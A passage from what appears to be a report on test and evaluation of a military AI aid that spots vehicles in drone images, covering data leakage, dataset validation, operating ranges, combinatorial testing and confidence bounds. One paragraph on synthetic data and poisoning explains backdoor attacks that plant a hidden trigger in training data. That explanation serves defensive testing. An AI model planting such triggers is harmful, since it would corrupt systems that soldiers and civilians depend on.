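If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 times that amount above its true score, or almost 91%. The developer submits this version, which appears to meet the limit of 90% although it is no better than the other 19. Versions of one model tend to miss the same vehicles, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours the developer. By choosing a version by its test score, the developer has in effect used the test set as a second validation set.

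The shared test set may also come from the same population as the training data. In the example, its eight flights cover the same two desert ranges, so a high score does not measure performance over forests. The manual requires the independent set to represent operations, draw on existing military planning scenarios and allow for erroneous inputs. The set should also include examples unlike the training data.

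However, the manual's condition for independence is weak. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three, but two frames taken a second apart are different instances. The Department of Defense guidebook describes setting aside 10 to 30 percent of a dataset for testing and dividing that portion between developers and outside testers. A programme could follow both documents and still test on images of vehicles that also appear in the training set. To prevent this, testers should keep all the data from each flight, and preferably from each location, in the same set.

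Withheld data also lose value with use. If testers tell the developer which vehicles the aid missed, the next version may improve on those vehicles and little else. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if the added data come from new flights.

### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a truck appears in ten frames of one flight, and the developer assigns each frame at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. If one frame is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is 0.2⁹, or less than one in a million, so the training set almost certainly includes at least one of them. The aid can then find the truck in testing because it trained on images of the same truck on the same road in the same light.

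Suppose 300 of the 500 test vehicles come from flights that also supplied training frames, and the aid marks 294 of them (98%). It marks 166 of the 200 vehicles from new flights (83%). The overall score is 460 of 500, the same 92% as before. The brigade will use the aid only on new flights, so it should expect the aid to mark 83% of vehicles.

Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured this kind of gap on VisDrone, a public dataset of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. When they divided the images at random, a small detector had an average precision of 38.0 on the validation images and 29.1 on a separate test set. When they kept related frames together, the figures were 30.6 and 29.2. The test score barely changed, but the random division made the detector look much better in validation. All three work for a company and were evaluating their own method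 of dividing data, so an independent repeat would be useful.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports a larger drop in detecting people in 2,898 thermal drone images. Venkat and Anjali inferred from the frame numbers that the images came from 39 recording blocks, all of which had frames in both the published training set and the published test set. Their detector found 32.7% of people with the published split, but only 12.3%, with somewhat more false alarms, when they held out whole blocks. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images that later served as test data, and they do not present it as a measure of leakage alone.

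A test set may even contain exact copies of training images. In one repackaged set of mountain search images, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images. Removing the copies changed their results by less than one percentage point, because they had already kept whole locations out of the training data.

Leakage is also common in datasets not recorded by drones. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, examined seven popular image datasets and found overlaps between training and test images in all of them, affecting up to 10% of a test set. They used a trained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then searched for pairs with nearly identical lists. A tester can run the same search on a developer's files, but finding no matches is weak evidence that the data has no leakage. At the chosen threshold, the method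 recognised every unaltered copy in a trial, but only 16% of copies that the researchers had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed.

Two images can also show the same place without looking alike. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, describes two driving datasets whose training and test drives revisit the same locations. When researchers separated the sets geographically, mapping methods scored significantly lower, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful. Flight logs with times and coordinates therefore guard against this overlap better than image comparison alone.

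Leakage can happen in other ways. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) summarises eight types listed by Kapoor and Narayanan. One is preparing training and test images together, for instance by adjusting brightness to an average taken over both. Another is giving the model information that it will not legitimately have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in "model info sheets" to detect and prevent leakage.

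### Verification, validation and accreditation

A dataset free of leakage and label errors may still be wrong for the mission. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore distinguishes verification, which means checking whether data are suitable for building and testing a model, from validation, which means checking whether they suit the intended mission and environment. The table lists the guidebook's criteria and shows how they apply to the example.

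| Feature | Verification | Validation | Finding for the vehicle aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Accurate | Relevant to the mission | Some are in dispute, and none separates military ambulances from other vehicles |
| Format | Practical for evaluation and training | Not applicable | Passes |
| Quantity | Sufficient to train the desired functions | Comprehensive for the mission | 12,000 boxes may be enough to train a model, but 75 vehicles on two ranges are too few for the mission |
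| Content | Consistent with current AI standards | Relevant to the mission | Drone images are the right kind, but most show convoys in a desert |
| Statistics | Free from poisoning and unwanted bias | Representative of real inputs and equivalent to them in operation | Military vehicles are much more common than the 1 object in 100 that the brigade will see |
| Lawfulness | Not applicable | Secrecy, property and privacy concerns dealt with | The mapping company's licence keeps testers out |

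The example nearly passes verification but clearly fails validation. An engineer who looks only at the files could miss the validation failure, because most of the validation column depends on facts about the brigade.

The demand for representative statistics has an exception for rare events, where the guidebook accepts that a representative training set may be insufficient or even counterproductive. A representative sample of 10,000 objects, for example, might contain only two vehicles of a rare but dangerous type. The brigade could train on extra examples of that type and test recall on a separate set that also contains extra examples, but it should still count false alerts on unsorted images.

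Accreditation is an official's approval of data for a specific use. Each part of the department decides who gives it, and the guidebook expects testers to insist on this authority for the independent test data. The example's images might merit approval for desert roads in spring, but using them for forested hills would require a new decision. As of February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its requirements for verifying, validating and accrediting datasets, so programmes had to work out the details themselves.

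### Synthetic data and poisoning

A programme may create synthetic data by computer drawing, by simulation or by altering real images, usually because real examples are rare, expensive or dangerous to collect. Synthetic data help only if the relationships the model will use are the same as in real images. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers and operators typically don't know beforehand which relationships those are. If the drawing software gives every truck on snow a sharp shadow, the model may learn to look for the shadow and fail in cloudy weather.

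The guidebook suggests comparing the two kinds of data with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Very different directions suggest a fault in the process that generated the synthetic images. Similar directions are only weak evidence that the images are sound, because a detail that misleads the model may account for little of the overall variation.

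The independent test set may also include synthetic items, but test plans must define which data are real and which are synthetic. Testers should report scores on each separately, since synthetic images can make a test too easy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such a case in radar imagery. The makers of the SAMPLE dataset simulated images from computer models of the actual vehicles in MSTAR, a public collection of real radar images, and matched real and simulated images by angle. The paper calls this alignment unrealistic. An army will seldom have an exact computer model of the particular enemy vehicle it needs to find.

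Attackers can poison, or deliberately corrupt, training, validation or test data. If an attack makes the aid worse overall, tests on withheld images should reveal it. A backdoor attack is harder to detect. The attacker plants examples that teach the model a wrong response to a particular trigger, such as a mark painted on a roof, and the aid works normally until the trigger appears. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) concludes that nobody can test against all possible triggers. The planted images may have correct labels, so relabelling them would not expose the attack.

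Prevention therefore matters more than testing here, and knowing where the data came from helps with it. If the army has kept its own 28 flights under its control, auditors can concentrate on the 12 that it bought. The programme can record a digital fingerprint of every file on delivery and compare it later, which reveals changes made after delivery but not poison that was already there. If one source turns out to be bad, the developer can remove its images and retrain the model. The withheld set needs the same protection, because anyone who can alter it can make a bad aid pass.

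The National Academies committee points out that camouflage and deception in the field can also corrupt images that a military later uses for training, so an enemy can do this without breaking into a computer.

### What the contract lets testers see

Most of these checks require access to the developer's files. The Department of Defense manual makes programme managers responsible for providing that access. It also directs test organisations to help shape contracts that give access to the training and validation data, the model's parameters, the training settings and the developer's computing environment. But a supplier has to provide only what its contract specifies, because the manual binds the department and not its suppliers. The contract should therefore name the files, give testers the right to copy and analyse them, and apply both terms to every retrained version.

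Since suppliers may charge for access to data, the Department of Defense guidebook suggests that a programme could invite bids with different levels of data sharing. Testers can then estimate what each level is worth. Suppose a supplier asks $10 million with full access and $9.2 million without. If testers would need another $1.5 million of flights to compensate for the missing data, the bid without access costs $10.7 million in total.

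Some suppliers will refuse to disclose their training data at any price, and makers of commercial language models (discussed in a later section) often do not disclose theirs. Testers still have several options. They can record the independent test set after the supplier delivers the model, so that none of its images can have been in the training data. They can ask an outside auditor to inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement, or ask the supplier to warrant specific facts, such as the countries and years the images come from. They can also test the aid directly, for example by blanking out the vehicles in some images to see whether it still raises alerts.

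Even so, testers cannot check the training labels or look for poisoned files, and they have fewer clues about where the aid will fail. It is therefore fair to permit its use only in conditions where the testers' own flights have produced good results.

### From provenance to responsibility

The manual's "traceable" principle calls for auditable data sources and personnel who understand how a system was developed. The manual does not explain how this would make anyone responsible for an error, but an example can show how.

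In January the brigade flies over snowy farmland. The aid marks a tractor, the tired analyst confirms it as a military vehicle, and a patrol wounds the farmer. Without records of where the data came from, investigators may learn only that the software and the analyst were wrong. With the data card, they can see that every real image dates from spring and that the only snow was computer-generated. If the programme also recorded its approvals, they can find out which official accepted the artificial images as a substitute, and why. That decision may have led to the error, and the official could have decided differently.

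The record also shows what the commander could have known, which matters because people usually deserve less blame for a danger they could not have discovered. A commander whose operating instructions said "never trained on real snow" took a known risk. If that warning stayed in the developer's archive, investigators should ask who left it there. Provenance records can therefore support responsibility only if the relevant part reaches commanders before they act, in a form they can use.

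Where the data came from also limits how far anyone may extend a test result. The 92% recall was measured on images of desert roads, and the record gives no reason to expect it on snow. An officer who relies on that figure in snow is making a separate judgement and should answer for it.

One good objection to this argument is that a record shows that a choice came before an error, not that it caused the error. The aid has too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why it marked the tractor. Engineers can test whether the choice was the cause by adding real snow images, retraining the model several times and checking whether the error disappears. This is expensive, but without the record they would not know which images to add.

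A complete record also does not show that the data suit the mission. Researchers have long known which vehicles MSTAR contains, from which angles the radar viewed them, and that the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same positions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in each image and trained a network on what remained. It still named the right one of ten vehicle types 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the vehicles scored 98.5%, so the background was not the only useful clue, but a high score on MSTAR does not prove that a network recognises vehicles.

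Shaya found a similar problem in a newer radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, whose documentation also names the scenes. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from three scenes with more clutter. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes only to 30.8%, so other differences between the scenes must have mattered too. The study is a single-author preprint, although each result averages three training runs. A tester could have learned from a record of the scenes that the new ones were different, but only a test could show how much this mattered.

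The hardest objection is that many people may contribute to an error without any of them being clearly responsible for it. The pilots flew in spring because the range was free then. A technician deleted blurred frames, as engineers often do, and a labeller with 20 seconds per image missed small vehicles. The programme office accepted the dataset because it met the contract. Each can point to a reasonable decision and to somebody else who should have caught the problem. A detailed record may even lead people to blame the wrong person, since the labeller's name is attached to the wrong box but nobody recorded who set the 20-second limit.

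Programmes can reduce this problem by recording decisions as well as facts, including who chose to use one labeller per frame and who approved the result. Accreditation is a good time to do this, because an official has to approve the data for a stated use. If the official approves the data for use in snow based on computer-drawn trucks, others can ask that official why. But it would be unfair to hold officials answerable unless they have access to the data, time to examine them and the power to refuse approval.

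## Setting the conditions in which the system may be used

The vehicle aid's assurance case includes the claim that the brigade uses the aid only in conditions that testers have covered. To support this claim, somebody has to write those conditions down. They form the aid's operating range, the stated conditions in which test evidence supports relying on it. Official texts also call this an operating envelope, a performance envelope or an operational design domain.

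To define an operating range, testers list the factors that could change the aid's performance and divide each into levels, such as bright sun, overcast and dusk for light. They test combinations of these levels and mark each set of conditions as supported, failed or untested. They then turn the results into limits that an analyst can recognise during normal work.

### Why an aircraft's limits are easier to write

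A few numbers can usually describe the limits of a physical system. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of an aircraft, whose limits are a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the permitted weather. Within these limits, the aircraft's behaviour generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly. Engineers also know from physics where to expect exceptions. For example, performance can change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, so they can plan extra tests there.

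Most learned models have no such theory, so nobody can calculate beforehand where a small change in the input will suddenly change the output. According to the guidebook, therefore, unacceptable results may occur at scattered points throughout the space of conditions, not just at its edges. For example, the vehicle aid might work from heights of 1,000 and 3,000 metres but fail at 1,700, because trucks seen from that height appear the same size as the sheds in its training images.

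An operating range for a learned model is a weaker guarantee than one for an aircraft. It can mark the conditions in which the aid has worked well enough on average, but the aid may still fail within them.

### Failures outside the familiar conditions

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from one used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the second sensor, although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

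This is one official's spoken estimate, with no count of images. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account cannot show how much of the drop came from the angle. But it shows why testers cannot use a model's own confidence to define its operating range, since the program's confidence was just as high in conditions where it usually failed.

Another case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by looking for objects in drone video. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, says that when it was used after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight on pictures of the Russian column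 heading for Kyiv. Manson gives no error rate for snow in the interview, and snow was only one of several things new to the models.

The retraining seems to have helped. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that by May 2022 a US Army corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, with a record of 267 in one day. Nobody has published how many of these targets were correct.

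Both cases are old, and the models involved have probably changed many times since. Newer accounts suggest that the problem remains. GZERO Media (2026) lists failure outside the training environment among the current limits of military AI, but gives no measurements. Bateman and Manson also discuss an attempt to move Maven's models from tasks such as finding tanks in satellite images to recognising Chinese warships from drones. By summer 2025 the models could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but the effort partly failed. Manson attributes the failure to late software, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting AI to many kinds of drone, so this case is weak evidence about operating conditions.

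Shaya's radar study, in which a network's accuracy fell sharply in more cluttered scenes, is stronger evidence, although it involved civilian vehicles.

### Choosing factors and levels

A factor belongs on the list if it varies in use, could plausibly change the aid's results and is something testers can set or at least record. Good sources of factors are the brigade's plans, its analysts' experience, past failures of similar systems and the gaps in the data card. For the vehicle aid, testers might choose six factors.

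| Factor | Levels | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, dusk | Changes shadows and contrast |
| Ground | Open, farmland, woodland, town | Changes the background and the objects that resemble military vehicles |
| Height | 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 metres | Changes the size of a truck in the image |
| Snow | None, lying snow | The training data contain no real snow |
| Camera angle | Straight down, steep slant, shallow slant | Changes the visible shape of a vehicle |
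| Haze | None, light, thick | Blurs the image, and staff deleted blurred frames from the training data |

Each level of a continuous factor, such as height, stands for a band of values. If "2,000 metres" means anything from 1,500 to 2,500, testers should fly at several heights in that band. Otherwise they will approve the system for the whole band after testing it at only one height. They should also define words like "thick" numerically, for example as visibility below 4 kilometres.

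The brigade can rule out some conditions before testing starts. The aid's training data contain no night images and no vehicles under camouflage nets, so testers mark both conditions as untested and use their flights to test others. If the brigade never flies over towns, testers can leave those out too. The National Academies committee concluded that how much testing is enough depends as much on the operators as on developers and testers, and much the same is true of which conditions to test.

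The six factors have 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 3 levels, which gives 648 combinations. A seventh factor with three levels would raise the number to 1,944. No brigade can fly that many tests, so testers have to choose which combinations to run.

### Covering every pair in twelve conditions

Testers can use combinatorial testing to choose which combinations of settings to test. Engineers developed the method for conventional software, where most failures involve an interaction between only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. If a failure needs only two particular settings, testers can find it without trying all 648 combinations, as long as every pair of settings appears in at least one test.

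The six factors form 15 pairs of factors. Light and ground have 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of levels, light and height have 3 × 3 = 9, and so on, for a total of 134. Each test condition contains one level of every factor, so it covers 15 pairs of levels. Covering all 134 takes at least 12 conditions, because each condition can contain only one of the 12 pairs for light and ground. For these factors, 12 conditions are also enough.

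The table shows one such set, with invented results for an improved version of the aid that was still trained on the desert flights. Each condition contains 100 military vehicles among 10,000 objects. As before, the aid passes if it marks at least 90 of the vehicles and produces no more than 360 alerts.

| No. | Ground | Snow | Light | Height (m) | Angle | Haze | Vehicles marked | Alerts | Result |
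|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Yes | Bright | 1,000 | Straight down | None | 97 | 270 | Pass |
| 2 | Open | No | Overcast | 2,000 | Steep | Light | 95 | 260 | Pass |
| 3 | Open | No | Dusk | 3,000 | Shallow | Thick | 52 | 190 | Fail |
| 4 | Farmland | No | Bright | 1,000 | Steep | Thick | 74 | 280 | Fail |
| 5 | Farmland | Yes | Overcast | 2,000 | Shallow | None | 94 | 520 | Fail |
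| 6 | Farmland | No | Dusk | 3,000 | Straight down | Light | 93 | 330 | Pass |
| 7 | Woodland | Yes | Bright | 2,000 | Straight down | Thick | 66 | 240 | Fail |
| 8 | Woodland | No | Overcast | 3,000 | Steep | None | 94 | 300 | Pass |
| 9 | Woodland | Yes | Dusk | 1,000 | Shallow | Light | 93 | 310 | Pass |
| 10 | Town | Yes | Bright | 3,000 | Shallow | Light | 94 | 350 | Pass |
| 11 | Town | No | Overcast | 1,000 | Straight down | Thick | 71 | 340 | Fail |
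| 12 | Town | Yes | Dusk | 2,000 | Steep | None | 95 | 340 | Pass |

A reader can check the table by picking any two levels of different factors, such as woodland and dusk, and finding a row that contains both (here, row 9).

The set is much less likely to reveal failures that need three particular settings at once. The six factors have 528 possible combinations of three settings, and the 12 conditions include 234 of them, or 44%. Covering them all would take at least 36 conditions.

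### Marking regions as supported, failed or untested

The aid failed in all four conditions with thick haze. Every other level appears in at least one condition that the aid passed, so thick haze is the likely cause, and testers mark that level as failed.

In condition 5, the aid found enough vehicles but produced 520 alerts. Six of the condition's 15 pairs also appear in conditions that the aid passed, which leaves nine that might be responsible. To find out which, testers change one factor at a time. They fly condition 5 again after the snow has melted, then with snow but over open ground, and the aid passes both times. Farmland with snow is the only pair from condition 5 that neither new flight contained, so testers mark that pair as failed. Perhaps tractors and hay bales look more like military vehicles against a white field.

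A failed test can also leave gaps in what testers know. They tried the aid over farmland in bright sun only in condition 4, where thick haze probably caused the failure, so they still do not know whether it works over sunny farmland. They can fill such gaps by repeating the four hazy tests in clear air.

Suppose the aid passes all four. Testers have now tried 18 conditions, and every pair they have not ruled out appears in at least one condition that the aid passed. Excluding thick haze removes 216 of the 648 combinations, and excluding farmland with snow removes another 54. The proposed operating range contains the remaining 378, but testers have tried only 13 of them. Even those 13 results could be partly due to luck, because 100 vehicles is a small sample. The next section covers confidence bounds.

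*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that testers need a large dataset to measure a model's performance across an operating region, but time and money limit how much they can collect live. It proposes combining evidence from simulations and trials of different realism. The brigade's testers could simulate all 378 combinations and check a sample of the results with live flights. They should separately mark regions tested only in simulation, since a simulator may leave out details that cause the aid to make errors.

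### Comparing training, test and operational conditions

The same counting method can show how well a dataset matches the conditions of use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage for combinations of any number t of factors. With t = 2, let U² be the set of all valid pairs of levels and D² the set of pairs that appear in a dataset D. The coverage of D is then

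|D²| / |U²|,

where the bars mean the number of pairs in a set.

The vehicle aid's real training images show open ground without snow. Suppose they also include two levels each of light (bright and overcast), height (1,000 and 2,000 metres), camera angle (straight down and steep) and haze (none and light), in every pairing. The images would then contain 41 of the 134 pairs, so their coverage would be 31%.

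Coverage compares a dataset with everything possible, but the brigade may care more about next month. Set-difference coverage compares two datasets directly. If S is the training data and T is another set, it is

|T² \ S²| / |T²|,

which is the share of pairs in T that are missing from S. A value of 0 means that the training data contain every pair in T, and a value of 1 means that they contain none.

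Suppose that in January the brigade will fly over snowy farmland and woodland, with the same light, heights, angles and haze as in the training data. These conditions contain 50 pairs, of which 26 involve snow or a new kind of ground, so the difference is 26/50, or 52%. The difference between the training data and the test set that the developer shares with testers may be 0%, since both come from the same desert ranges.

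The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to define when a test is adequate. It suggests two criteria: how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the same interactions between features as the operational environment. It sets no threshold for either. The 12 conditions do well on the second criterion because they contain all 50 of the January pairs. However, the aid failed on one of those pairs, farmland with snow, so including a condition in the test does not by itself support using the aid in that condition.

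Coverage also predicts error poorly. The training data contained no real snow, yet the aid passed its tests over snowy open ground. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* cites research in which datasets with greater coverage produced better models, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that in earlier studies the usefulness of such measures depended heavily on the dataset. One reason may be that a pair counts as covered after a single image. Another is that coverage counts only the listed factors. If vehicle colour matters but isn't listed, coverage can reach 100% even if every vehicle is green. The measure is best used to find missing tests.

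### The dispute over untested combinations

Testers have direct evidence for 13 of the 378 combinations and must decide what to say about the other 365. The two American documents differ on this point.

The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". It also assumes that a system has "quantified bounds" and requires test plans to account for anything in the environment that might push the system beyond them. It recommends combinatorial testing, among other methods, which according to its glossary allows "pseudo-exhaustive" testing.

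The guidebook, however, warns that standard statistical techniques, such as covering arrays (sets of tests like the 12 conditions above), may be insufficient for learned models. Its main objection is to interpolation, or estimating results between the tested points.

Suppose the aid finds 96% of vehicles from 1,000 metres and 92% from 3,000, and that repeated flights at each height differ by only a percentage point. A straight line between the two results predicts 94% at 2,000 metres. The small differences between flights make this prediction look precise, but they show only how repeatable the results are at the two tested heights. If the aid finds only 60% of vehicles from 1,700 metres, these tests will not reveal it. According to the guidebook, such methods therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is and to miss its worst behaviour.

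The manual's requirement is still reasonable. No two flights are exactly alike, so a commander who relied on the aid only in conditions identical to a test could never use it. The manual also does not require the rationale to rest on interpolation, and the important question is which claims each method can support.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions will probably reveal simple causes of failure, such as thick haze or snowy farmland that reliably defeats the aid. They are much less useful for finding scattered failures. If 20 of the 378 combinations were bad in no particular pattern, testing 13 combinations would miss all 20 about half the time.

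To estimate the aid's average error, the brigade could list the flights it expects within the range, draw some at random and measure the aid's errors on them. Because every listed flight has the same chance of selection, the estimate does not depend on the aid behaving smoothly between test points. It applies only while the brigade's flights resemble the list, and it does not identify which combinations of conditions produce large errors.

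Testers should trust interpolation only where they have checked it. They can predict the recall at ten heights between the tested ones, fly at those heights and compare the results. If the predictions are close, the line is probably a fair guide to how recall changes with height, although recall could still dip in a narrow range between two of the new points. The guidebook recommends looking for the worst cases with adversarial search, a method of finding inputs that make the model fail, which the next section explains. The search can prove that failures exist, but it does not measure how often troops will meet them.

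Testers who sample the range well can therefore meet the manual's requirement for average performance. They usually cannot meet it for every combination of conditions, and a test report should not imply that they have. For example, testing can support a bound of "at least 90% of vehicles on the flights we expect", but not "at least 90% in any permitted conditions".

### Limits an operator can recognise

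The analyst cannot consult a table of 648 combinations before each flight. According to the guidebook, one of the new challenges of testing learned systems is describing problem regions concisely to operators and decision makers. Testers need short rules based on what the analyst can see on the screen or read in a weather report.

| Finding | Rule for the analyst |
|---|---|
| The aid failed in thick haze, with visibility below 4 kilometres | Switch the aid off when reported visibility is below 5 kilometres |
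| It failed over farmland with snow | Search farmland by eye whenever there is snow in the picture |
| Tests covered heights of 500 to 3,500 metres | Ignore the aid's alerts when the displayed height is outside these limits |
| Nobody tested it at night | Do not use the aid later than 30 minutes after sunset |
| Nobody tested it on vehicles under nets | Tell the commander that the aid may miss covered vehicles |

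The haze rule includes a margin of one kilometre because weather reports are inexact and haze can thicken during a flight. The last rule is different because an analyst can see snow but usually cannot see whether the enemy has hidden a truck under a net. No rule can therefore keep the aid within its operating range where nets are concerned, and the commander has to know that vehicles may be present even when the aid gives no alerts.

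Simpler rules are easier to remember but can exclude conditions in which the aid would be useful. Suppose analysts keep forgetting which ground is off limits in snow. The brigade could ban the aid in all snow, but this would cut the range from 378 combinations to 216 and leave analysts without help for much of the winter. Testers should check with users whether they can follow the more precise rule. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. Software can help by warning when the drone flies too high or the picture looks unfamiliar, as the later section on run-time checks discusses.

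A narrow operating range can also make mistakes easier to notice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that in narrow uses people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like, so they can check the AI's work. This seems right for an analyst who knows the area, but less so for a commander who sees only a list of coordinates.

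Some military planners would also set the range by the consequences of error. In the interview with Bateman, Manson describes an argument about a possible war in the western Pacific. US forces would give civilian ships time to leave a stretch of sea, then treat everything in it as hostile and use algorithms that can detect ships but not reliably identify them. The algorithms would be no more accurate there, but planners expect the algorithms' errors to harm fewer civilians. The argument depends on the area being empty of civilians, which the aid's test results cannot establish. US ships in the area would also be at risk.

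The same reasoning applies to the brigade on a smaller scale, since aiming artillery requires a stricter standard than sending a drone. The operating range should so specify the decisions the aid may inform as well as the conditions. The analyst's instructions for the vehicle aid could begin, "Use only to choose where to look next."

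## Measuring whether results are predictable within those conditions

Once the vehicle aid has an operating range, testers still have to measure how dependable its results are within that range. Results are predictable if their error rates, variation and kinds of failure stay within bounds stated beforehand, such as the brigade's minimum recall of 90%.

No single number can show whether an aid's results are predictable. An aid may find 92% of vehicles on average but miss different ones after every retraining, give high confidence scores to its worst mistakes, or fail almost completely from one height. Testers therefore need to answer four questions, each with its own method.

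| Question | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it right? | Count correct results on independent cases and compute a confidence bound | k/n, with the lower bound r that solves P(K ≥ k) = 0.05 |
| How much do repeated runs differ? | Train the model several times on the same data, and test every version on the same images | s = √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² / (m − 1)) |
| Does its stated confidence match its accuracy? | Group the alerts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct alerts | Σ (nᵢ/n) × gapᵢ |
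| How bad is its worst result? | Search the operating range for the conditions with the lowest recall | the minimum of recall(c) over all conditions c in the range |

In the first row, k is the number of correct results in n trials, and K is the number that chance would produce if the true rate were r. In the second, rᵢ is the recall of one of m training runs and r̄ is their average. In the third, nᵢ is the number of alerts in a group.

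### How often the aid is right

Suppose the improved aid marks 460 of the 500 military vehicles in the testers' independent set. Its measured recall is 92%, but another 500 vehicles would give a slightly different figure. A confidence bound shows how much luck may have helped. To find the 95% lower bound, testers look for the true recall at which the aid would mark 460 or more vehicles only 5% of the time. If p is the share of vehicles that it misses, they solve

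Σ C(500, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)^(500 − j) = 0.05,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to 40 misses and C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j vehicles out of 500. A statistics program gives p ≈ 10.3%, so the lower bound on recall is 89.7%. The test narrowly fails to support the claim that the aid marks at least 90% of vehicles. Two more hits would have been enough.

The 95% figure describes the method. If testers computed such bounds for many systems, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or below the true recall.

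Small tests support much weaker claims. The aid passed seven of the 12 test conditions in the previous section, each with 100 vehicles. With so few vehicles, it would have to mark at least 96 to support a true recall of at least 90%. It did so only over snowy open ground in bright sun, where it marked 97. A pass with 93 vehicles marked is compatible with a true recall of about 87%. Adding the seven passes together gives 661 of 700 vehicles and a lower bound of almost 93%, but this overstates the aid's performance because it leaves out the five conditions it failed.

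The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Fifty trucks photographed on one flight share the same light, dust and camera settings, so the aid tends to find or miss them together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is here the number of vehicles per flight and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 500 vehicles come from ten flights of 50 and ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 3.45. The test is then worth about 145 independent vehicles, and the lower bound on recall drops to about 87%. Twenty flights with 25 vehicles each would have given the testers more information for the same amount of labelling.

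### What a test without failures supports

Some errors are so serious that a programme hopes to see none in testing. An earlier section gave the example of a requirement that the aid mark fewer than one ambulance in 1,000. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that the aid leaves n independent ambulances unmarked is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p or n grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

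(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and applies it to published series of keyhole operations with no reported deaths or lost limbs from major blood vessel injuries. The upper bound on the true risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

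Completing 30 trials without a failure supports the claim that the aid's failure rate is at most 9.5%. Testers need 299 such trials to support a claim of at most 1%, and 2,995 for at most 0.1%. If the aid fails once, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% claim.

Testers cannot feasibly certify every combination of conditions separately, because running 299 clean trials in each of the example's 648 combinations would take 193,752 images. Even the 378 combinations in the proposed operating range would take 113,022. More photographs of the same ambulance would add little, because they are not independent trials. Testers could instead draw 299 cases at random from the whole range, but a clean result would support only a claim about the average failure rate across that range.

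A cautious bound can mislead planners who treat it as an estimate. If a planner assumes that the aid marks 1% of ambulances because 299 clean trials could not rule out that rate, the planner may choose a slower search method that harms more people. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such bounds may backfire when used in later calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior (how likely each failure rate seemed before the test) and updates it with the results.

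When a test produces no failures, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimated failure rate. After 299 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1/301, or 0.33%. Another common prior, also meant to assume little, gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should put real knowledge into the prior, such as results from similar systems. In a military programme, though, much of that knowledge comes from the supplier, who has a reason to be optimistic. A test report can give the bound from the test data alone and separately give any estimate that relies on earlier evidence, along with the source of that evidence.

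### How an average hides a weak region

Even a precise average can conceal conditions in which the aid is nearly useless. Suppose it finds 97.4% of vehicles in open positions, which make up 95% of all vehicles, and only 50% of those parked beside buildings. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 97.4% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 95%.

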